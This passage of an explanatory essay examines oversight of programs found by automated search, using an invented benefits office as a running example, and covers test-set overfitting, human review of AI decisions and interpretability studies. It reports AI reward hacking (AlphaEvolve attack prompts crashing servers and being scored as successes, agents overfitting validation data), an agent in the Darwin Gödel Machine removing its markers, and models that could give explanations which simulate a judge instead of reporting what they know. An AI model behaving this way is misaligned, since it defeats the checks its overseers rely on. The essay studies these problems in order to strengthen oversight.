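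Suppose the invented office sets the threshold at 2 points. A program that scores 94% on the open claims and 93% on the sealed ones gets the answer "94%". One that scores 94% and 90% might get "90.4%", and that answer uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering. Questions that don't expose overfitting don't use any of it, so the office can ask a great many of them. In the random-number experiment, Thresholdout prevented the classifier from overfitting to the held-back cases.

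The guarantee needs more data than a small office is likely to have. To keep 20,000 answers within 2 points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 32,000 claims, and its large constants raise that number further. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than the proof demands, and the method still worked. An office with 900 claims could do the same, but the theorem would not apply, so the office would be relying on experience with other data.

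Reusing a test set may not cause much overfitting. Mania and colleagues point to studies that built new test sets for well-known benchmarks and found little or no overfitting from years of reuse. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, report similar results for AI agents that develop machine-learning models. They tested agents on eight datasets and suggest that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, so they can't contain much information about the test set's quirks. A fresh agent given the training data and a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) largely matched the original agent's performance.

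In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. Their models did at least as well as those of agents that saw full scores. An office could therefore reveal much less about its held-back claims without harming the search much.

The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce the model from a short description. An office could use the same test. If somebody rebuilds a program from a one-sentence summary and the open claims, and the program's advantage disappears, that advantage may well have come from accidents in the test set. It could also have come from a complicated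 but correct rule that doesn't fit into one sentence.

I would not apply the reassuring studies directly to the invented office, because their test sets are much larger. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points at the average accuracy of the programs studied. Even the luckiest of 20,000 independent programs would gain less than a point by chance. With the office's 900 claims, chance could add five times as much.

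### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind researchers ran into several of these problems when they used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers for Gemini, Google's language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes their work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. It takes little compute to run, but one trained on short prompts may miss an attack buried in a very long prompt.

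The team gave AlphaEvolve a simple existing probe and let it rewrite the design. Ordinary training set the numbers inside each probe. One run produced about 2,500 designs and scored them based on weighted error rates on validation data. The team then retrained the chosen designs on its final mixture of data and tested them on prompts deliberately different from those used in training and validation.

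| Result on test data | Starting probe | AlphaEvolve's final probe |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted test error | 3.53% | 2.53% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.88% | 4.76% |
| Missed jailbreaks | 2.40% | 11.28% |
| False alarms on long, ordinary prompts | 0.0% | 1.72% |

The search produced a probe that did better than the starting probe on the main measure, and the improvement was statistically significant. The best probe that people designed for the same training data did practically as well, at 2.50%. But the search's gain in the test was smaller than its scores had led the team to expect. Kramár and colleagues think a large early improvement in the search score came partly from luck, because training a probe starts from random numbers and some starting points happen to suit the score. They reduced the problem by training each candidate several times.

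The search score did not include jailbreaks, which are known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. AlphaEvolve's final probe missed more than four times as many jailbreaks as the starting probe, and an earlier design from the same run missed 42.28% of them. The team knew this only because it tested and reported jailbreaks separately.

The test data were not fully held back, because the search score used some long-context data that the team otherwise reserved for evaluation. The new probe also improved most at detecting attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues disclose the overlap and argue that it probably did not distort the results much, because the design also performed strongly with a different language model and public datasets. But on those datasets it did about as well as the starting probe, so the results are better evidence that the design is sound than that the search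 improved it. The datasets also did not cover the long prompts on which the starting probe failed.

The result also depends on a value judgment about how much a missed attack matters. The team first gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight it later used, and raised the weight because probes were missing too many attacks. Under the earlier weight, the starting probe had a test error of 0.94% and AlphaEvolve's final probe had 0.96%. The later weight is reasonable for a program meant to catch attacks, but people should settle such weights before they see results on the held-back data.

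The team also encountered reward hacking when it used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that attack the model. Some candidates were so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluation function counted the missing answer as a success. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, watching measures that the search does not optimise, and finding out why they lag before starting a larger run. This is sensible, but each round lets the held-back measures influence the next search. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) similarly suggests using a separate check to stop overfitted programs from becoming parents. That check also becomes part of the search, so a final test would need different data.

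### Who should hold the sealed claims

The people who run the search have the strongest reasons to look at the sealed claims again, so somebody else should hold them. For the invented office, the national audit office could do this. The engineers would send it a finished program, and the auditors would run the program on their own machines and return one number, or only a pass or fail. An instruction not to look is a weak safeguard, as the agent that removed its markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation files out of the agents' workspace, except in the experiment meant to cause overfitting.

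The auditors should log every use of the held-back data: the date, the exact version of the program, who asked, what they learned and what they changed afterwards. They should publish the number of earlier uses with each score, because 92% on the thirtieth attempt is weaker evidence than 92% on the first. They should also log informal remarks. An engineer who hears that the program did badly on prisoners' claims learns more than a score would reveal, and the next program will probably contain a clause about prisoners.

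Sealed claims run out, so the office has to keep collecting them. If it set aside 75 disputed claims at random each month and had a panel decide them independently, it would have 900 new ones after a year. That would be enough for one good test a year, but not for testing a new program every month. The standard error on 75 claims is about 3.5 percentage points, so the auditors could not reliably tell a program that is 90% accurate from one that is 94% accurate. The office would have to replace its program less often or pay the panel to decide many more claims.

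Keeping test data perfectly sealed does not correct wrong labels or make old claims represent people who have only recently started to apply. Suppose the program decides 95% of repeat claimants' cases correctly but only 70% of first-time claimants' cases. If first-time claimants bring one in five disputes, the program is 90% accurate overall. If a factory closes and their share rises to half of all disputes, accuracy falls to 82.5%, and the office makes about 88 mistakes a month instead of 50. The program would still score 90% on last year's sealed claims, so the office would have to monitor it after release to discover the change.

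## Can people understand the programs that search produces?

Monitoring can show the invented benefits office that its program has started to make more mistakes, but somebody has to understand the program to say why. Understanding covers three abilities: predicting what the program will do with a new case, finding a fault in it, and explaining why the search selected it over the other candidates. A person can have one of these abilities without the others.

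### A five-line rule with a fault

Suppose the invented office adds hospital admission and discharge dates to its files, and a new search returns this rule for late claims:

```
if days_late <= 7: return "pay"
if days_late <= 14 and earlier_claims == 0: return "pay"
if admitted <= deadline and discharged >= deadline: return "pay"
if days_late <= 30 and appeals_won > 0: return "pay"
return "refuse"
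```

The rule contains a fault that most readers would miss. A claimant who is still in hospital has no discharge date, and the office's database stores a missing date as 1 January 1900. The condition in the third line then fails, because 1900 is before the deadline. As a result, a patient who applies from hospital 20 days late and has never won an appeal gets a refusal, while someone who went home the day after the deadline and applied just as late gets paid.

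A reader can't see the fault without knowing that the law excuses lateness caused by a hospital stay, that people apply from hospital, and how the database stores a missing date. Officials probably know the law and the claimants, while an engineer knows the database, so either could study the code for an hour and approve it without noticing the fault.

Prediction is easier. Anyone who can compare dates will predict the refusal if the file shows "1 January 1900". If the screen shows an empty box instead, most caseworkers would predict "pay". That wrong prediction would be a useful clue to a fault, so the office could ask people to predict the program's answers on unusual files.

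The code does not show why the search chose it. For example, nothing in the second line shows why the limit is 14 days and not 10. An engineer could change the limit to 10 and score the program again. If the program then got 834 of the 900 past claims right instead of 837, the reason for the 14-day limit would be that it gets three more past claims right. That explanation would be true, but a claimant who applied 12 days late may not think it a good one.

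### Ways to make a program readable

People can limit the size of a program, such as a rule list or a decision tree. In a rule list, the first condition that fits a case decides it. In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines the next one, and a sparse tree has few questions. A tree with at most five yes-or-no questions for each case has up to 32 end points, and a tree with at most ten has up to 1,024. To predict one decision in the larger tree, a reader follows at most ten questions, but to rule out a fault, the reader may have to consider all 1,024 end points.

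People can also restrict the language the search writes in. The invented office could allow only comparisons between a fact in the file and a fixed number or date, joined by "and" or "or". No program could then multiply the days of delay by the number of earlier claims, although a long series of comparisons could approximate this. The restriction would also exclude some good programs, such as Google's scheduling rule, which needs division.

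A third method is to train a simple program to imitate a complex one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced an influential version called VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER starts with a neural network that has learned a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation. It trains a decision tree on the network's choices and lets the tree act. It then records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, adds those choices to the training data and trains the tree again.

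Some mistakes matter more than others, so VIPER gives each situation *s* a weight of

*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*V*(*s*) is the network's expected result from that situation, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its expected result if it first takes action *a*. The minimum is over all actions. The weight is large when the worst action would lead to a much worse result than expected, so the tree's training emphasizes those situations most.

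Rudin's criticism of imitations does not apply if the office deploys the tree itself, because a black box no longer makes the decisions. But the tree will probably inherit many of the original program's faults, and a tree that imitates a 5,000-line program well may be too long to read.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. In four randomised experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

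The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. A comparison group had no model. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

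Participants who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Following it would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The short formula made participants better at predicting the model's prices, but seeing a formula, short or long, made them worse at correcting a large mistake. The last apartment was a made-up one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price for it was far too high. Participants who could see a formula stayed closer to that price than those who could not.

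The second experiment divided the prices by ten to match typical American housing and produced the same pattern among 750 new participants. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model, and the difference in correcting mistakes disappeared. The fourth had 800 participants and used only the two-fact model. The difference returned, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning also improved corrections overall. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment, which the fourth experiment supports but doesn't prove.

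These results are serious evidence against the assumption that visible code makes people better overseers. But the participants were laypeople recruited online to estimate prices, not to audit a model. The researchers themselves could see from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they chose apartments that would expose this weakness. They acknowledge that a black box would have been harder to analyse.

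The invented office could use both findings. Officials and engineers would read the program before deployment and try to break it. Caseworkers would see the claim first, with a warning if it was unusual, and could open the code if they wanted to.

### People who check formal rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, ran an experiment in which the only task was to find a fault. They studied formal specifications in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time, such as "reach the flag within ten steps and never touch an opponent".

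Each of the 62 participants saw 30 positions from a game of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. A specification could be valid, invalid because no plan could meet it, or invalid because some plan that met it would lose.

Participants got an average of 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to get 15 right.

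Participants usually approved specifications, including those that allowed blue to lose, so most of their errors were mistaken approvals. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader of the invented office's five-line rule could easily make the same mistake by trying an ordinary hospital file, getting "pay" and checking no others.

Putting the specification into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the English. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat better. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

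The experiment is a limited guide to professional work. Participants had little practice at an unfamiliar task, and those who answered badly lost only a small bonus. On the other hand, the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, far fewer than most real systems would need. Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to people who check real robots. They also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

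*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, tried to improve people's checking through active learning. Its full title describes the logic as "still tricky", even with active learning.

Other researchers give people concrete cases to judge. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates example behaviour that a formula allows, so users can see whether they wrote what they meant. The developers found it useful even though they had a background in logic, but this is based on their own experience, not a trial.

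In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels example sequences of events and answers questions in ordinary language. The system works out a specification from the answers, so the person doesn't have to write the formula.

The invented office could similarly show an official a claim on which two candidate programs disagree and ask which answer is right. If each reply ruled out half of the remaining programs, 15 replies would reduce 20,000 candidates to one. Real questions would seldom divide the programs so evenly. If every candidate refused people who were still in hospital, the official would never be asked about them, because no two programs would disagree.

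### Overseeing the search while it runs

When a search produces thousands of candidates, a person also has to choose which programs to examine closely. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve handled this by judging outputs and charts. Liang and colleagues built EvoMaestro for what they call semantic oversight, in which experts follow the ideas behind a population of programs, check them against the code and results, and decide which to develop.

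The researchers first interviewed eight software engineers and graduate students, each of whom explored a finished search of about 50 programs in an existing interface. Participants complained of too much information and too little explanation. They could see scores and code but struggled to tell what approach a program took or how it differed from another. An expert on the research team had been pasting code into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was.

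EvoMaestro shows the search as a tree of programs, with summaries written by a language model. An expert can write suggestions in ordinary language, merge programs or ban a line of descent. For a merge, the system recommends partners for the chosen program, by default weighting their difference from it at 0.6 and their score at 0.4.

By default, the interface also flags any program that scores at least 15% higher than its parent. This would draw attention to a large jump caused by reward hacking. In the invented office, though, it would not flag a hack that raised the score from 88% to 91%, an improvement of only 3.4%.

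Liang and colleagues compared EvoMaestro with the existing interface in a study of 12 people, three of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews. Each participant used both systems for 25 minutes, on different tasks. On average, they rated how well they could understand the search 6.20 out of 7 with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with the existing interface. Median workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, was 3.08 with EvoMaestro and 4.25 with the existing interface.

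Participants also had to look for programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluation function. Liang and colleagues do not report how many such programs participants found or how often they were right. The study therefore shows that people felt they understood more and worked with less strain, but not that they got better at finding faults. The confident experts in Siu's experiment are a reason not to equate feeling that you understand a program with being able to find its faults.

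In a longer demonstration, a co-author understood EvoMaestro's programs well enough to suggest an improvement. He worked with the system for about 16 hours over seven days on a network routing problem, and noticed that the best programs he inspected used at most 20 of the 50 seconds they were allowed. He suggested that the search use the rest, and the next program raised the score from about 44,000 to 44,500. He spotted this weakness in the running times, before he asked for an explanation of the code. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that his involvement in the project makes him an unusually motivated user.

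### How developers cope with generated code

Professional programmers already oversee a lot of code they did not write. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used software agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

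Developers began overseeing an agent well before it wrote any code. They restricted what it could do, then worked out a plan with it and broke the job into small parts. Few watched the agent while it worked. Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished code, which developers found hard because they had not written it. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each time an agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the fix might have changed other parts of the code.

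An office that replaces its program every month would face the same repeated work.

To save time, many of the developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed code and summaries for anything odd. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another ran the same request through two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed.

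Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not laziness. Interviews can't show how many faults got through, and practice may have changed since 2025. But trusting a program because it passes tests is especially risky with automated search, which selects programs for doing well on those tests.

One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests, which is close to the argument for control through the objective. Other developers still read every line when the code was part of a larger system and colleagues needed them to know exactly how it worked.

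*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes a similar experience with an AI system for mathematics. The system's wrong answers were fluent and looked like its right ones. For example, a solver that found nothing because of a rounding defect looked the same as one that found nothing because no solution existed. The author began asking what independently known result each claim had been checked against, and what the output would look like if it were wrong. The invented office's engineers could ask both questions about a program without reading all of it.

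### Informed oversight and machine-written explanations

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called a more general version of this difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer who rewards a system needs the information the system has, or the system may earn the reward by doing something the overseer would reject. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states this in terms of an action *y*, its true value *U*(*y*) and the overseer's score *B*(*y*). The score gives the right incentive if it is an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the system, which roughly means that the system has no information that would let it predict where the score is wrong.

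Oversight is hard even if the overseer is more intelligent than the system. A brilliant manager may not be able to tell that a clerk has invented a phone call, because only the clerk knows whether it took place. The overseer could look at the system's thought processes, but would then have to understand how it thinks, according to the article on *informed oversight*.

In automated search, hidden knowledge is more likely to be in the language model that writes the candidates than in a short decision program. The invented office's five-line rule contains none. But suppose a model adds a clause that refuses claimants who have no email address, with the comment "reduces incomplete files". The model may have information suggesting that these claimants rarely appeal, so refusing them raises the score, but the officials see only the clause and the comment.

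Officials could ask a language model to explain the program. If they train the model by rewarding explanations that seem right to them, the training might produce either of two systems. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), following earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, distinguishes a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, from a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the evidence available to the judge. Both can earn the same rewards whenever the officials judge correctly. The difference matters when the officials are mistaken, which is when they need the explanation.

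Better judgement during training may not be enough to solve this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues formally that a training strategy may produce a system that simulates the evaluation, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The result applies to strategies that do not favour one system over another when both remain capable under changed conditions, so it would not cover a strategy that somehow favoured honest systems. It also does not show that every explanation is dishonest.

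*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also gives reasons for optimism. It cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover some information about truth from a model's internal activity. It proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, aiming to make it behave in use as it would under an ideal evaluator.

Even a perfectly honest explanation would not reveal side effects that the system did not know about. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, people could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system knew and always judged its outputs correctly, but they would not be protected from these side effects. Such effects are likely to be common with automated search, because a line of code can survive purely on its score. Perhaps no person or model ever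 worked out that the rule with the number 37 would hurt chronically ill claimants, in which case officials could not find this out by asking the model.

Machine-written summaries mostly require readers to trust the summariser instead of the program. EvoMaestro's users gave their highest rating to the chat that explained code, but Liang and colleagues warn that its explanations may be plausible but wrong. Adding a second summariser helps only if its mistakes are different from the first one's.

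Officials need to trust a language model much less when they ask it for something they can check. They have to trust a claim that the program treats hospital patients correctly, but they can test a claim that it refuses a patient with no discharge date by running the program on that patient's file. Language models are therefore more useful for suggesting faults than for showing that there are none, since a list of confirmed faults may be incomplete.

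### What formal verification adds

Readers try a few cases and stop, whereas a verifier can check the invented office's guarantee for hospital patients against every possible file *x*:

*H*(*x*) ⇒ *D*(*x*) = pay

*H*(*x*) means that the claimant was in hospital on the day of the deadline, and *D*(*x*) is the program's decision. A verifier looks for a file that satisfies the left side but is refused. It either finds one, proves that there is none, or reaches its limits without settling the question.

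For the five-line rule, it could return a patient who was admitted to hospital a week before the deadline, has no discharge date and applied 20 days late. The official would not have to read the program to see the fault. Small programs and decision trees are usually easier to verify. For example, Bastani and colleagues proved that one of VIPER's trees would never lose a toy version of the game Pong.

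Whether the verifier finds this fault depends on how the office defines *H*. An engineer might use the same database fields as the program and define *H* as "admitted on or before the deadline and discharged on or after it". That definition would also exclude patients with no discharge date, so the proof would succeed and the office would go on refusing these patients.

Language models can help write the formal statements. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) tested a tool for this with seven master's students who had six weeks' experience of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The students had to write the conditions that must hold before a program runs, after it runs, and each time it repeats a loop. Each student did three tasks by hand and three with the tool. With the tool, they succeeded on 18 of 21 tasks (85.7%).

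The tasks were standard exercises with known answers, such as sorting a list or testing whether a number is prime, and came with tests that only a correct specification would pass. No such tests exist for "good cause" in disputed claims, so officials would have to judge the machine's specification themselves. Siu's experiment suggests that they might approve a wrong one, though a single sentence about hospital stays is much easier to check than a page of temporal logic.

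Even with verification, people therefore have to decide what the program should guarantee under the law and work out what the fields in a file mean. The office would do best to have a benefits-law official and a database engineer write *H* together, then test it on real files, including one from someone still in hospital.

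## Do people who review single decisions correct the wrong ones?

Suppose the invented benefits office proves the wrong guarantee, and its program starts refusing people who are still in hospital. A caseworker who reviews each decision is then the last person who can stop a wrong refusal before it reaches the claimant. In most experiments, people in this position have corrected fewer errors than is assumed in the rules on human oversight, though results are better for some tasks and some ways of organising the work.

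### Why reviewers miss errors

If the office allows four minutes for each of its 500 disputed claims, review takes about 33 hours a month. Caseworkers spend 30 of those hours confirming the 450 correct decisions and three hours and 20 minutes on the 50 wrong ones. If a better search raised the program's accuracy to 98%, they would spend 40 minutes on the ten remaining errors.

Rare errors also make it harder to stay alert. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests in a row stop paying close attention to them. They are writing about AI agents, but a caseworker who has just signed 20 correct refusals is in much the same position.

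Time pressure and fear of blame also push reviewers to agree. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) reports that people with very little time to decide follow the algorithm closely to save mental effort. People have a reason to agree if they expect blame for departing from the algorithm but not for following it. If reviewers in the invented office must spend 15 minutes justifying each disagreement in writing, agreeing takes four minutes and disagreeing takes 19. Correcting all 50 errors would add 12.5 hours to the month's work.

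Caseworkers cannot detect some errors, however carefully they read, because the file omits the relevant fact. For example, they cannot tell that a refusal is wrong because a landlord withheld the claimant's post if the file does not mention it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong, is a different problem. More time with the file may reduce automation bias, but it will not help caseworkers find errors caused by missing information.

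Barot describes a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients. Those who saw a program's recommendations did about as well as those who did not, and both groups did worse than the program alone. When the program disagreed with a panel of experts, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who decided unaided.

People may follow bad advice for reasons other than deference to machines. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, doctors received advice labelled as coming from an AI system or from a person, although people had written all of it. Bad advice led to worse diagnoses under either label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed it because they had not formed a view before reading it.

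People can also trust a program too little. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even when the human forecasts had up to twice the error rate. A caseworker who remembers one absurd refusal by a program might start overturning its correct refusals.

### Bankers and recruiters with a discriminatory AI

In one of the largest experiments on professionals, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people with the final say prevent discrimination when an AI system recommends it (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

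The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up numbers, then received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300 and decided how much to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

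They then asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The bankers earned more if the applicant they chose repaid more, and the recruiters earned more if theirs solved more sums. About a third of the participants had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

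| | Banking: average repaid on a loan of 100 | Hiring: average correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI's own recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI's own recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Access to an AI did not improve the professionals' choices, and they would have earned more by following it. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, so the warning about discrimination apparently did not change how much they relied on the AI.

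Their choices still shifted toward the generic AI's bias, and they were less likely to choose Italians when using it. The effect on women is less clear. A shorter paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the generic AI turned a preference for women into discrimination against them. The full report's detailed results show this reversal mainly among male professionals.

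Gaudeul and colleagues call the main pattern algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the AI, but partly to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred, so frequent disagreement is not by itself a sign of good review.

The experiment probably understates what professionals can do in their own jobs. Without AI, their choices were no better than random ones, and a banker's experience may not help much in predicting how a stranger will repay a loan in a game. The professionals also had no financial incentive to be fair. The experiment may also overstate the AI's lead, because the researchers trained and evaluated the models on the same 528 applicants.

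Real employers may not reward fairness either. In interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals said they represented their employer's point of view and did not express any willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Caseworkers in the invented office would rarely get such feedback, because most people whose claims are wrongly refused never appeal.

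An office also cannot find out how much its reviewers rely on a program by asking them. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it.

### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

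They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
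| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks that create something, such as a text or picture | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People working with a program did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone. An office that compares assisted caseworkers only with unassisted ones would therefore see an improvement even if the caseworkers were making the program's decisions worse.

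The last two rows matter most for case review. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

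Disputed benefit claims have a fixed set of answers, and in the invented office the program is right 90% of the time and an unaided caseworker 80%. In cases like this, people and AI together usually do worse than the AI alone. In the hotel task, human involvement reduced the AI's 18-point lead by 4 points. If caseworkers reduced the program's 10-point lead by the same share, the office would make about 61 mistakes a month instead of 50.

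These are averages over very different experiments, mostly on tasks that researchers built for them. A newer study of legal work, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), had a better result. People checked the legal requirements for default judgments, which are rulings against defendants who have not responded to a lawsuit. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, reviewers closed the gap on most requirements and even did better than the assistant. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers got right.

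This task is more like assessing a benefits claim than the tasks with hotel reviews or birds are. Reviewers may have done well because each requirement gave them something specific to look for in the file. If so, that is a reason to ask caseworkers separate questions about dates, hospital stays and documents before they approve a refusal.

### Why override rates prove little

The override rate, the share of a program's decisions that reviewers change, is easy to collect. A very low rate suggests that reviewers are rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it. In the SCHUFA case, the banks' near-automatic refusals were good evidence that the score was deciding the outcome, but they did not show how many were wrong.

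Suppose caseworkers in the invented office override ten of its 500 decisions a month, or 2%. If the program is 98% accurate, those ten could be all of its errors. If it is 90% accurate, the caseworkers left at least 40 wrong decisions in place. The office can't tell from the override rate which is true.

A higher override rate is no more conclusive. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges departed from the recommendations of the PSA, a tool that assesses defendants' risk before trial, in 30% of cases. Yet their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from a control group's. The review also describes some judges who outperformed algorithmic recommendations, so an average can hide the value of individual reviewers.

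Reviewers may correct the wrong decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Judging an override also requires knowing the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is difficult when people dispute what the right answer is, as they do about fairness in hiring. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision. People can also dispute what counts as "good cause" for a late claim, although an independent panel could at least establish how often qualified people disagree.

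### Does reviewing erode the skill it needs?

One of Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" is that people who stop doing a task may lose the skill to take it over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, an office's reviewers will get worse over time, and an experiment on newly trained caseworkers will overstate how well they review decisions after three years.

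Their paper argues from other people's research and reports no new experiment. It cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and programmers' own accounts of losing familiarity with code they had to review. Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work, such as doctors who get help finding growths during an examination. A caseworker who checks finished decisions has a different job. The colonoscopy study was also observational, so it has trouble ruling out other causes for a change in performance.

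Caseworkers who only approve or reject a program's answers may become worse at deciding claims because they get less practice. But Mitchell and colleagues do not show how quickly the skill fades or how much practice would preserve it. The invented office could find out by having every caseworker decide 20 claims a month without the program for two years and comparing those decisions with a panel's.

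They also describe a feedback loop that would matter a great deal to an office using automated search. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals, so careless approvals can teach a system to produce whatever tired people approve. In the invented office, if caseworkers correct ten of this month's 50 mistakes and nobody appeals the rest, the other 40 go on file as correct outcomes, and matching them becomes part of the next search's objective.

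### Which remedies have measured benefits

A reviewer who records a provisional decision before seeing the program's answer can then compare the two. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, this step removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's formula. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend it, and add that it leaves a record for auditors. They cite early evidence, however, that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

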